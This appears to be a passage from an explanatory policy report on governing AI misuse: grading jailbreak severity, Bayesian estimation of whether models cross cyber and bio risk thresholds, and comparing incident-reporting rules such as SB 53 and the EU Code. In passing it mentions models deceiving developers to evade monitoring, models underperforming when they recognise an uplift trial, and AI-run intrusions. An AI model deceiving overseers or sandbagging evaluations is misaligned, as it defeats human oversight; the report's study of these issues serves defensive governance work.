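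Outside researchers also have an interest in the grade, because a higher one may bring them reputation, or money where a company pays bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals would limit both sides' influence. Each company would publish criteria detailed enough for an expert to apply, and researchers could appeal to an independent specialist. If the company overruled the specialist, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published totals. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish how long fixes took. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

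Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also credit Anthropic for its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. For chemical and biological jailbreaks, where an error could kill more people, it still requires people to be admitted to its bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this difference reflects the pressure Anthropic was under after the suspension more than the severity of the risks.

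A common scale is of little use for jailbreaks that are never reported to someone who will grade them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google, which is helping to draft the scale, excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

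Resilient Cyber also doubts that AI developers should own the scale and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also founding members, so the same companies are involved in two scales that may not agree.

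The developers have since moved towards an industry-run scale. The Frontier Model Forum had published nothing on jailbreak severity by early September, judging by its *Publications* page. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

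The Frontier Model Forum could bring in companies that Anthropic didn't name as partners in June, because it lists Meta and OpenAI as members, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. As of early December 2026, the Forum's system is still a proposal, and no member appears to have committed to publishing a grade for every jailbreak it confirms. All six members develop AI models, so adopting the system would not by itself answer the objection that companies are grading their own safeguards.

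## Using Bayesian networks to weigh misuse evidence against a threshold

A severity grade describes only one jailbreak and a case study only one user or group, so a preparedness team has to combine many such findings with its test results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI leaves this to the overall judgement of a panel of company leaders. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities by stating how the probability of each depends on the others. They chose cyberattacks because there is more data on them than on most dangers from AI.

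### What the existing thresholds leave open

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cyber thresholds that AI developers had published, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They found five common problems.

| Problem | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Too much attention to novel threats | A company may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks |
| Yes-or-no cut-offs | A model just below the line counts as safe, and new evidence can't raise the estimate by degrees |
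| Vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant" | Two people can read the same evidence differently |
| No clear baseline | Comparing each model with earlier AI models can make growing danger look normal |
| Unclear scope | The threshold may not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model |

A few companies use numbers in their thresholds. The AI developer Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's first framework suggested a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later dropped this figure. These numbers describe how capable a model must be, but not how sure the company must be that it has reached that level.

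According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks, its member companies broadly agree on two thresholds: a model that significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that completes whole attacks without human help. The Forum recommends using several evaluations and sources of evidence together to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but it too considers it unclear which combination is enough.

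The Forum gives real-world evidence a clearer role at an earlier stage. It advises companies to update their threat models, including the main assumptions, in response to threat intelligence and incident reports. It also considers misuse information useful for improving safeguards. But it doesn't explain how much one confirmed attack should count when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

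### Updating an estimate

An invented example shows the simple rule for combining evidence. Suppose a preparedness team wants to know whether a model gives low-skilled attackers large uplift. Before looking at any misuse records, it puts the probability at 20%.

The team then needs a likelihood ratio for each observation: how much more probable the observation is if the model gives large uplift than if it doesn't. It also converts its 20% into odds by dividing the probability that the hypothesis is true by the probability that it is false, which gives 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Then

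new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The first observation is a rise in the average risk score of banned accounts, similar to the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of Anthropic's accounts at medium risk or above. The team thinks this has a probability of 0.8 if uplift is large and 0.5 if it is not, since better detection could also cause the rise. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the odds become 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. This corresponds to a probability of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%.

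Suppose the team had instead learned of a verified case in which an unskilled user broke into a well-defended network with the model's help. The team puts the probability of finding such a case at 0.3 if uplift is large and 0.02 if it isn't. The ratio is 15, so the odds become 3.75 and the estimate rises to about 79%.

| Hypothetical observation | Probability if uplift is large | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 20% |
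|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average account risk rises | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| Verified intrusion by an unskilled user | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
| Similar intrusion, but nobody has verified the user's skill | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 37% |
| No verified intrusion of this kind | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 15% |

The team would probably not see a verified intrusion even if uplift were large, but the one it saw is strong evidence because it would be far less likely if uplift were not large. A total of 5,000 bans could be almost equally probable whether or not uplift is large, since it depends on the number of users and the strictness of the filters. Its likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the estimate would barely change. The bans also don't count as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence, because one change to a filter could have produced most of them.

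The difference between 37% and 79% comes from careful investigation. Investigators have to rule out that the user was an expert posing as a beginner, that a partner did the hard part, and that a free hacking tool would have worked as well. Each explanation they eliminate lowers the probability of finding such a case if there were no large uplift.

The last row shows that a period without a verified case is weak evidence. It lowers the estimate by only five points, while finding a verified case raises it by 59.

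The probabilities also depend on how many attackers the company observes. A company with a huge number of users should expect an occasional case even without large uplift. If the company watched ten times as many attackers, and each group of the original size had the same chance of producing a case, the probability of at least one case would be 97% with large uplift and 18% without it. The likelihood ratio would fall from 15 to about 5, and finding at least one case would raise the estimate to only 57%.

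### Adding a second cause

A Bayesian network extends this rule to many quantities. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. In the example, large uplift and better detection would each have an arrow to the average risk score. The team would then need four probabilities of a rise in the score instead of two.

| Hypothetical probability that average risk rises | Detection improved | Detection did not improve |
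|---|---|---|
| Uplift is large | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Uplift is not large | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the team considers an improvement in detection equally likely either way, the two rows average 0.8 and 0.5, as before. But the team can now also use evidence about detection itself. If it rescores old accounts with the new classifiers and finds that detection did not improve, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.65 ÷ 0.10 = 6.5, and the estimate rises from 20% to 62%. If detection did improve, the ratio is only 1.06 and the estimate ends at 21%. The network therefore shows that the team needs to check whether detection improved, because the same rise in risk scores can be fairly strong evidence or almost worthless depending on the answer.

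Jackson and colleagues would build a full network by breaking a threshold into measurable parts, connecting them with arrows, and setting the probabilities using tests, threat intelligence, historical data and expert opinion. A team can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. For example, it might count an estimate of 30% as six successes in 20 cases. If it then observed eight successes in ten real cases, the combined estimate would be 14 successes in 30 cases, or about 47%.

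### The phishing example

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a sample threshold. A model crosses it by changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or by causing a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They divide attackers' methods into six areas, including finding vulnerabilities and stealing credentials, and then work through phishing, which falls under social engineering.

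| Part of the phishing problem | Evidence that could set its probabilities | A finding they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic messages and websites | Capability tests and attempts to get past refusals | Popular models convincingly imitated well-known brands without a jailbreak |
| Choosing and studying targets | Capability tests and threat intelligence | 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, against 12% for traditional ones |
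| Automation | Tests of planning and tool use, and prices of criminal AI services | Researchers using ChatGPT created a basic phishing page in 29 seconds on average |
| Volume | Historical counts and studies of uplift at different skill levels | Observed attacks rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025 |
| Defence | Tests of filters, response times and staff training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages in one study, with no false alarms |

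The example network includes nodes for the model's command of language and for email filtering. It outputs the probability that an employee opens a malicious email.

The filtering node matters because better filters can offset more persuasive messages. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of phishing messages. With the click rates in the table, traditional messages would succeed 1.2% of the time and AI-written ones 5.4%. If a new filter let through only 2% of the AI-written messages, they would succeed 1.1% of the time. Attackers would then do no better than they did with traditional messages under the old filter, even though recipients click on AI-written messages far more often.

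An opened email is far from enough to show that a model has crossed the sample threshold, which concerns the balance between attackers and defenders. Jackson and colleagues don't calculate the probability that any model has crossed it, and they acknowledge that there is still no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Some of the evidence would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The count of phishing attacks, for instance, starts more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so much of the increase may have other causes.

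Misuse cases could also help test a finished network. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether it would have predicted the GTG-1002 espionage campaign from the information available beforehand.

### Networks with numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build networks with actual probabilities for nine kinds of cyberattack. They divide each attack into steps that must all succeed, then multiply together the probabilities that each step succeeds if the previous one did. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

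The evidence about AI in these networks comes from two benchmarks, each a set of hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. Human or simulated experts estimate how a model that can solve a given task would change each part of an attack. The AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

Murray and colleagues warn that their Bayesian networks can't give every conditional probability, such as how likely one step is to succeed given success in another. Investigators of misuse often need such probabilities. For example, they may see a user moving through a victim's computer network and want to know how the user got in. The Bayesian networks can be used to estimate harm from a benchmark score, but they would need more probabilities before investigators could use them to infer much from a case like this.

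Murray and colleagues need information about failed attacks as well as successful ones, but attackers mostly disclose their successes and victims often disclose nothing. Enforcement data could help fill this gap because an AI company sees many attempts that fail, although it often can't tell what happened after the user left the chat.

### From a test result to expected deaths

Even if a team knew that a model had crossed a threshold, it would still have to work out how much harm might follow. GovAI does this for lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. Its model multiplies six quantities:

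1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as DNA suppliers' checks
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does.

A capability test, such as a randomised trial, supplies the second quantity. In GovAI's scenario, where an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to make an influenza virus, the number of people who could do such work rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000.

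The annual probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that GovAI considers less likely to attempt an attack. At the baseline, GovAI assumes that about 0.3 in a million capable biology PhDs would attempt one each year, compared with 0.03 in a million capable science and engineering graduates.

GovAI's estimate assumes that AI has reached the specified abilities, so a company that was unsure would have to combine it with its own probability. If it thought there was a 20% chance that its model had crossed the line, the annual risk of an epidemic would be 0.2 × 1.0% + 0.8 × 0.15%, or 0.32%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 15 would raise the 20% to 79% and the annual risk to about 0.82%. (This assumes no safeguards and that everyone relevant has access to the model.)

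Misuse records are most directly evidence of how many people attempt misuse. GovAI rates the available evidence on this as low and notes that national security agencies may have private data. AI companies also have private data, but if fewer than one capable person in a million tries each year, most companies will never see a real attempt and can use their records to do little more than rule out much higher rates.

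### Where the probabilities come from

Finding good inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. The result in the intrusion example depends on three invented numbers, and a real team would often have little better to use. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One estimated a quantity at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

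Trials can also be noisy. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people had five hours to plan how to recreate the 1918 influenza virus, using either the new Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The developers caution that a single submission could substantially change a group's average. If there were ten people in each group, one participant who scored 50 points higher would raise the average by five. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model may also perform worse if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial, so a low score could mean either that the model provides little uplift or that it recognised the trial.

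A result of "79%" is therefore far too precise. Giving a range for each input and checking how the answer changes would be more honest. The next table shows the results of varying one input at a time in the verified intrusion example.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% to 30% | 63% to 87% |
| Probability of the case if uplift is large | 0.2 to 0.4 | 71% to 83% |
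| Probability of the case if it isn't | 0.01 to 0.1 | 88% to 43% |

The estimate is 18% with all three inputs at their least alarming values and 94% with all three at their most alarming. The uncertainty remains, but this sensitivity analysis shows where most of it comes from. The team would learn most by finding out how easily an unskilled user could have succeeded without the model, partly because it knows least about that.

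### Cases that share a cause

A second verified intrusion would add little evidence if the second user had copied the first one's software. Once that software exists, another success might have a probability of 0.6 if uplift is large and 0.5 if it isn't. The second likelihood ratio would then be only 1.2, and the estimate would rise from 79% to 82%. If the two cases were independent, the team could multiply the odds by 15 twice, and the estimate would reach 98%.

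It is easy to mistake related misuse records for independent evidence. Several accounts can belong to one person, and several case studies can rely on the same investigator's judgement of what counts as unskilled. The team can add a shared cause to the network as another node, but only if it knows about that cause.

### Convenient inputs

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose reassuring numbers. If it sets the probability of a fluke at 0.1 instead of 0.02, the verified intrusion raises the estimate only to 43%, and an outsider would struggle to prove that 0.1 is wrong. The estimate also depends on the choice of experts. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues also asked Claude for estimates while it played five different experts. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than Claude did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons.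 Sellers of security products can have the opposite incentive, and Jackson and colleagues caution that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand.

A holistic judgement is open to the same pressure, and the bias is harder to see because nobody has written down the assumptions. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing their numbers will show experts where they disagree. GovAI's model is available as an online calculator, so readers can replace any estimate they distrust. A company could also record its likelihood ratios for several kinds of case before investigators find one, which would make it harder to discount an inconvenient case.

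Outside experts can supply some of the probabilities. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed GovAI's work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to GovAI's own figures. But their 90% range for the higher figure ran from 0.1% to 3.3%, and GovAI's from 0.15% to 13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts and 22 forecasters of how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if AI models passed certain tests, which is the kind of conditional probability a network needs. Agreement among experts is still weak confirmation, because they may all rely on the same sparse evidence.

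How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If a company strengthens its safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, even an estimate of 18% is enough reason to act, as was the original 20%. But it might withdraw a model from sale only if the probability were above 50%, and a range from 18% to 94% doesn't show whether it is. Jackson and colleagues want companies to specify in advance which probabilities trigger which actions. They add that how much risk people should have to tolerate is a question for society that can't be answered with statistics.

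## Incident definitions and information sharing between companies and governments

A company could more reliably estimate what its model adds to an attack if it knew what other companies had found, but organisations would have to describe their findings in comparable ways. Existing and proposed schemes classify the same findings very differently. California and the European Union have each defined incidents that AI developers must report, researchers have proposed rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, and six large AI companies have agreed to share some information voluntarily.

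### Two legal definitions

California's law on the most powerful AI models, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Any of four events counts:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
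- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

To be reportable, most misuse by customers would have to qualify as a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The natural reading is that a developer has to report misuse only once it has done harm on that scale.

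Deception by the model is the only critical safety incident under SB 53 that doesn't require harm, and it concerns how the model behaves towards its developer, not what users do with it. A developer that bans someone planning a biological attack therefore doesn't have to report it, however close the attack was. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. The legislature wanted reports to help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but under this definition, required reports of misuse would reveal such a capability only after a disaster.

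The EU's definition of an incident requires much less harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, uses the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" and sets reporting deadlines that depend on what happened.

| Hypothetical event | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone poison one person, who dies | No report | Report within 10 days |
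| A model gives expert-level help with a biological attack that kills 60 people | Report within 15 days | Report within 10 days |
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no known injury | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt | Report within 15 days | No deadline of its own |
| A company blocks a would-be attacker's requests and closes the account | No report | No incident report, but possibly a new risk assessment |

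The deadline for reporting stolen weights does not fit well with the AI Act, which generally requires harm for an event to count as a serious incident. The Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would resolve this by counting any theft of weights as a critical safety incident. For misuse by customers, however, it keeps California's condition that a catastrophic risk must already have caused harm.

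The entry about a new risk assessment depends on how the EU Code treats near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't require an incident report, but it can require a company to update its Model Report, which explains to the EU's AI Office why the company considers a model's risks acceptable. The Code lists near misses involving the same or a similar model among the events that may seriously undermine this justification.

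This is the most direct legal route from a misuse case to a judgement about a model, but the company still decides what the case shows. If a classifier stopped an attacker at the first question, the company could argue that the near miss supports its justification, because the safeguard worked. If the attacker got three weeks of correct answers and then gave up for unrelated reasons, the justification would be hard to defend.

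The contents of the reports also differ. Under SB 53, a report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Under the EU Code, it covers the model, the chain of events, and a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The EU list is much closer to what a preparedness team needs, but it doesn't include the user's skill or what they could have done without the model.

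SB 53 contains something like a baseline for uplift. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". So a company can't dismiss a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot would have given it too. Anthropic's jailbreak scale lacks this protection, since better tools elsewhere can lower a jailbreak's grade. But SB 53's exclusion covers only information, and much of the help in the cyber cases was work that Claude carried out rather than information it provided.

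### Escalating before the harm is known

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, April 2026; since retitled) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from several countries. The criteria cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, and a combined category of large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. Each incident is assigned one of three levels: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

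An assessor goes through the criteria in order, first checking that AI was a cause and that the incident isn't outside the scheme's scope. Three events lead straight to "escalate": help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. For any other incident, the assessor considers whether to group it with related incidents that share a root cause, and grades the harm from 1 to 5. (The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has a similar scale, from negligible to catastrophic.) Harm at level 4 or 5 that spreads across borders also leads to "escalate". Further criteria cover near misses and irreversible damage that affects other countries. A near miss leads to "alert" if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries may share.

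Gomez and colleagues argue that acting before anyone has confirmed harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. The last condition fits AI companies well, because their investigators may see a model help with a weapon but can't see the laboratory where someone uses the answers. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require a country to report even one case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

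Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues criticise the law for requiring injury or property damage, but property damage appears only in its separate definition for protecting whistleblowers. The reporting definition is therefore narrower than they say, which strengthens their criticism.

They tried their criteria on ten real incidents and related cases. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Two of the discarded cases bear directly on enforcement data:

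- **An alleged ricin plot in India:** The authorities disrupted it, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, so it fails the first criterion.
- **A school shooting:** OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with the user who later carried out the attack. The assessors discarded the case because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it.

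Excluding the shooting is reasonable if the only purpose is to decide whether several countries must act together. But the same rule would be a poor way to choose which cases to keep, because it excludes a case where enforcement data might have saved lives. The test also covered only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different results.

Some harms never appear as a single incident. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest a method from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI harm would likewise trigger escalation only if it rose abnormally.

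That would suit a preparedness team that wanted to notice a sudden increase in serious biology requests. It would also have the same problems as classifier hits, because a slightly stricter filter could push the count past the tolerance overnight. Gomez and colleagues add that companies need common categories first. OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment" overlap but differ, so nobody can add the two together or set one tolerance for both.

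### What AI companies share with one another

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about serious risks from AI. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
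- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about possible attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as those useful for making weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

In the agreement, "threats" covers threats to the models, not every threat that a user poses to other people. Someone who opens an ordinary account and asks plain questions about a toxin hasn't broken into or manipulated anything. Their case would fit the agreement only if they used a jailbreak or got around an access restriction, or if the model's answers revealed a worrying ability.

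In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information from all three categories. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many reports members exchanged that year or how many concerned real users.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including safeguards, threat detection and model evaluations. A preparedness team could turn another company's misuse case into a test of its own model. The Forum has used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on requests that could serve harmful or harmless purposes in biology and cybersecurity.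 Building such tests may be the best use of a shared case, since a test can measure an ability of which the original record gives only weak evidence.

### Four findings under each scheme

The next table applies the definitions to four kinds of finding, whether or not each rule was in force at the time. The mass ban is a general example, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of its 11.4 million bans involved fraudulent accounts. The other three are the chikungunya grant application that Claude's classifier blocked, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and the eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors worked without biology classifiers. Gomez and colleagues gave the campaign its "escalate" grade. The other entries are interpretations of the published wording, and some are debatable.

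| Finding | SB 53 | EU Code | Escalation proposal | Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass ban of fraudulent accounts | No place | No place | Discard | Threats, if the accounts got around access controls |
| Blocked biology request from a trained researcher | No place | Not an incident; arguably a near miss | Discard | Threats, if the researcher got around access controls |
| Completed AI-run intrusion | No place on the known facts | Serious incident: report within 5 days, or 2 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | Escalate | Capabilities of concern, and threats if the attackers manipulated the model |
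| Months-long gap in classifier coverage | No place as an incident | Not an incident; grounds for updating the Model Report | Alert or discard | Vulnerabilities |

The intrusion receives the widest range of grades. It goes directly to the highest level of the escalation proposal, although cyberattacks aren't among the three events that lead there automatically. The assessors may have interpreted loss of the developer's control broadly. In California, the intrusion would probably not count as an incident. There is no public evidence that it caused mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and because people directed it, it might not meet the condition of "no meaningful human oversight" either.

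California's damage limit applies to a single incident, which adds another uncertainty. Suppose an attacker used one AI system against 30 companies and caused $40 million in damage at each. If the campaign counts as one incident, the damage is $1.2 billion and exceeds the $1 billion limit, but if each company counts separately, no incident comes close. A preparedness team would judge the model equally capable either way. SB 53 has no rule for adding related incidents together, but the escalation proposal includes one, based on EU rules for banks and other financial firms.

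The biology request shows that a case's classification can depend on whether a safeguard worked. The request doesn't meet the automatic trigger for help with a weapon because Claude refused to help with the application. If Claude had written it, as Opus 5 did for the orthopoxvirus researcher, an assessor would have to decide whether help with dual-use research is help with a weapon. Gomez and colleagues deliberately leave out the applicant's intent, which would seem to settle the question, because assessors can rarely establish it at that stage. Without it, the trigger could cover a great deal of ordinary virology or miss a state weapons programme that describes its work as vaccine research.

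The classifier gap fits poorly into any scheme built around events. Nobody knows of an attack that the gap nearly allowed, so on a strict reading it was not a closely averted incident, and the escalation proposal would exclude it. An assessor who read the definition more loosely would issue an alert because other companies may have made the same mistake. Under the EU Code, evidence that a risk assessment is "materially inaccurate" is reason enough to update the Model Report, even without a near miss, and Anthropic did revise its February rating after finding the gap.

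California might also learn of the gap from reports required by SB 53. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under the law, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so the contractors' work might count as internal use, although the law doesn't settle the point.

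The Forum's agreement comes closest to covering all four findings, but it has no severity levels. A member could put a trivial jailbreak and an eleven-month gap in the same category, and a recipient would have to read both reports to learn which mattered. A jailbreak severity scale could rank the jailbreaks, but not the other findings.

### What a common schema would add

Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that companies can detect patterns across their services only if they have shared definitions, compatible record formats and agreements on exchanging data. In the chikungunya case, for example, the researchers used a platform that offered several companies' models, so each company saw at most part of their work.

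Comparable records could also help companies estimate what share of misuse they detect. Suppose company A has confirmed 40 people seeking serious help with biological weapons and company B has confirmed 30. When they compare records, they find six people on both lists. B has therefore caught six of A's 40, which suggests that it detects about 15% of such people. If its 30 cases are 15% of the total, the total is

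30 ÷ 0.15 = 200.

Together the companies have found 64 people, so both have missed about 136. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many of them appear in a second catch.

The method assumes that everyone being counted tried both companies' models, and that being caught by one company doesn't change a person's chance of being caught by the other. The second assumption is doubtful. Careless users are easy for both companies to catch, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The companies would also have to compare lists before passing each other leads. Even so, a rough lower estimate would be better than none.

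Governments have begun working on common formats. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, and the European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems are meant to follow the OECD "wherever possible". The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) still lists global harmonisation as an unresolved difficulty, along with a dispute over whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive.

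Companies and governments can use a common schema for incidents without agreeing on a common severity score. An intrusion, a blocked request and a classifier gap differ mainly because the first involves harm done, the second an attempt and the third a failed safeguard. If the schema had separate fields for harm, the model's contribution and the safeguards' performance, a regulator could sort incidents by harm and a preparedness team could sort them by the model's contribution.

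### The objections

The comparison between companies A and B works only if they can recognise the same person. That requires names, payment details or some other identifier, and users may not expect one company to pass these to another. The companies could exchange scrambled identifiers that reveal only matches, but they would miss people who use a different email address for each service. Mistakes would also do more harm. When Anthropic wrongly suspended the fintech firm Belo's accounts, Belo could have turned to another provider. If every company had acted on a shared list, Belo might have lost access to all of them. Companies would avoid most of this danger if they used shared records to estimate rates and not to ban people automatically.

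Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle, because a shared list of unwanted customers could look like an agreement between competitors to refuse service. For this reason, the Forum built legal safeguards into its agreement. In June 2026 its director told a committee of the US Congress that companies still needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This supports changing or clarifying the law more than it counts against a schema.

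Secrecy and useful reporting are hardest to reconcile in biology. A root cause analysis that includes a user's inputs could contain the information the classifier was meant to block. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the EU Code allows redactions where other EU law requires them. A schema could go further by recording the stage of the work and the kind of help given while omitting the organism and method. Preparedness teams would lose some detail, since the importance of an answer may depend on exactly which problem it solved. They could request the full record through a more restricted channel when the coded version looked serious.

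The Frontier Model Forum is most concerned about over-reporting. It warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that the important ones get lost, and that companies will interpret vague definitions differently. It therefore prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and other early warnings. It also fears that members will share less if a voluntary disclosure can trigger a legal duty to report.

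If a flag alone counted as a near miss, the hypothetical company with 100,000 classifier hits would have to report them all, although nearly all were false alarms. If the definition covered only cases that a trained reviewer had confirmed as serious, the company might report about ten. Specifying in law the stage of review at which a case must be reported would therefore prevent most of the unnecessary reports.

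The Forum's preference for voluntary channels is less convincing, because its members would bear the duty to report and so have an interest in keeping it narrow. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most dangerous events first and have the least incentive to disclose them. They also cite aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim also count events that could have caused harm as incidents, and treat mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of the same design. A reasonable compromise would be to require companies to report a small class of confirmed near misses, with protection from blame, and to keep reporting of less serious signals voluntary.

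From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state currently defines these incidents so narrowly that a summary could list no cases of misuse even if companies had caught dozens of serious attempts in time.
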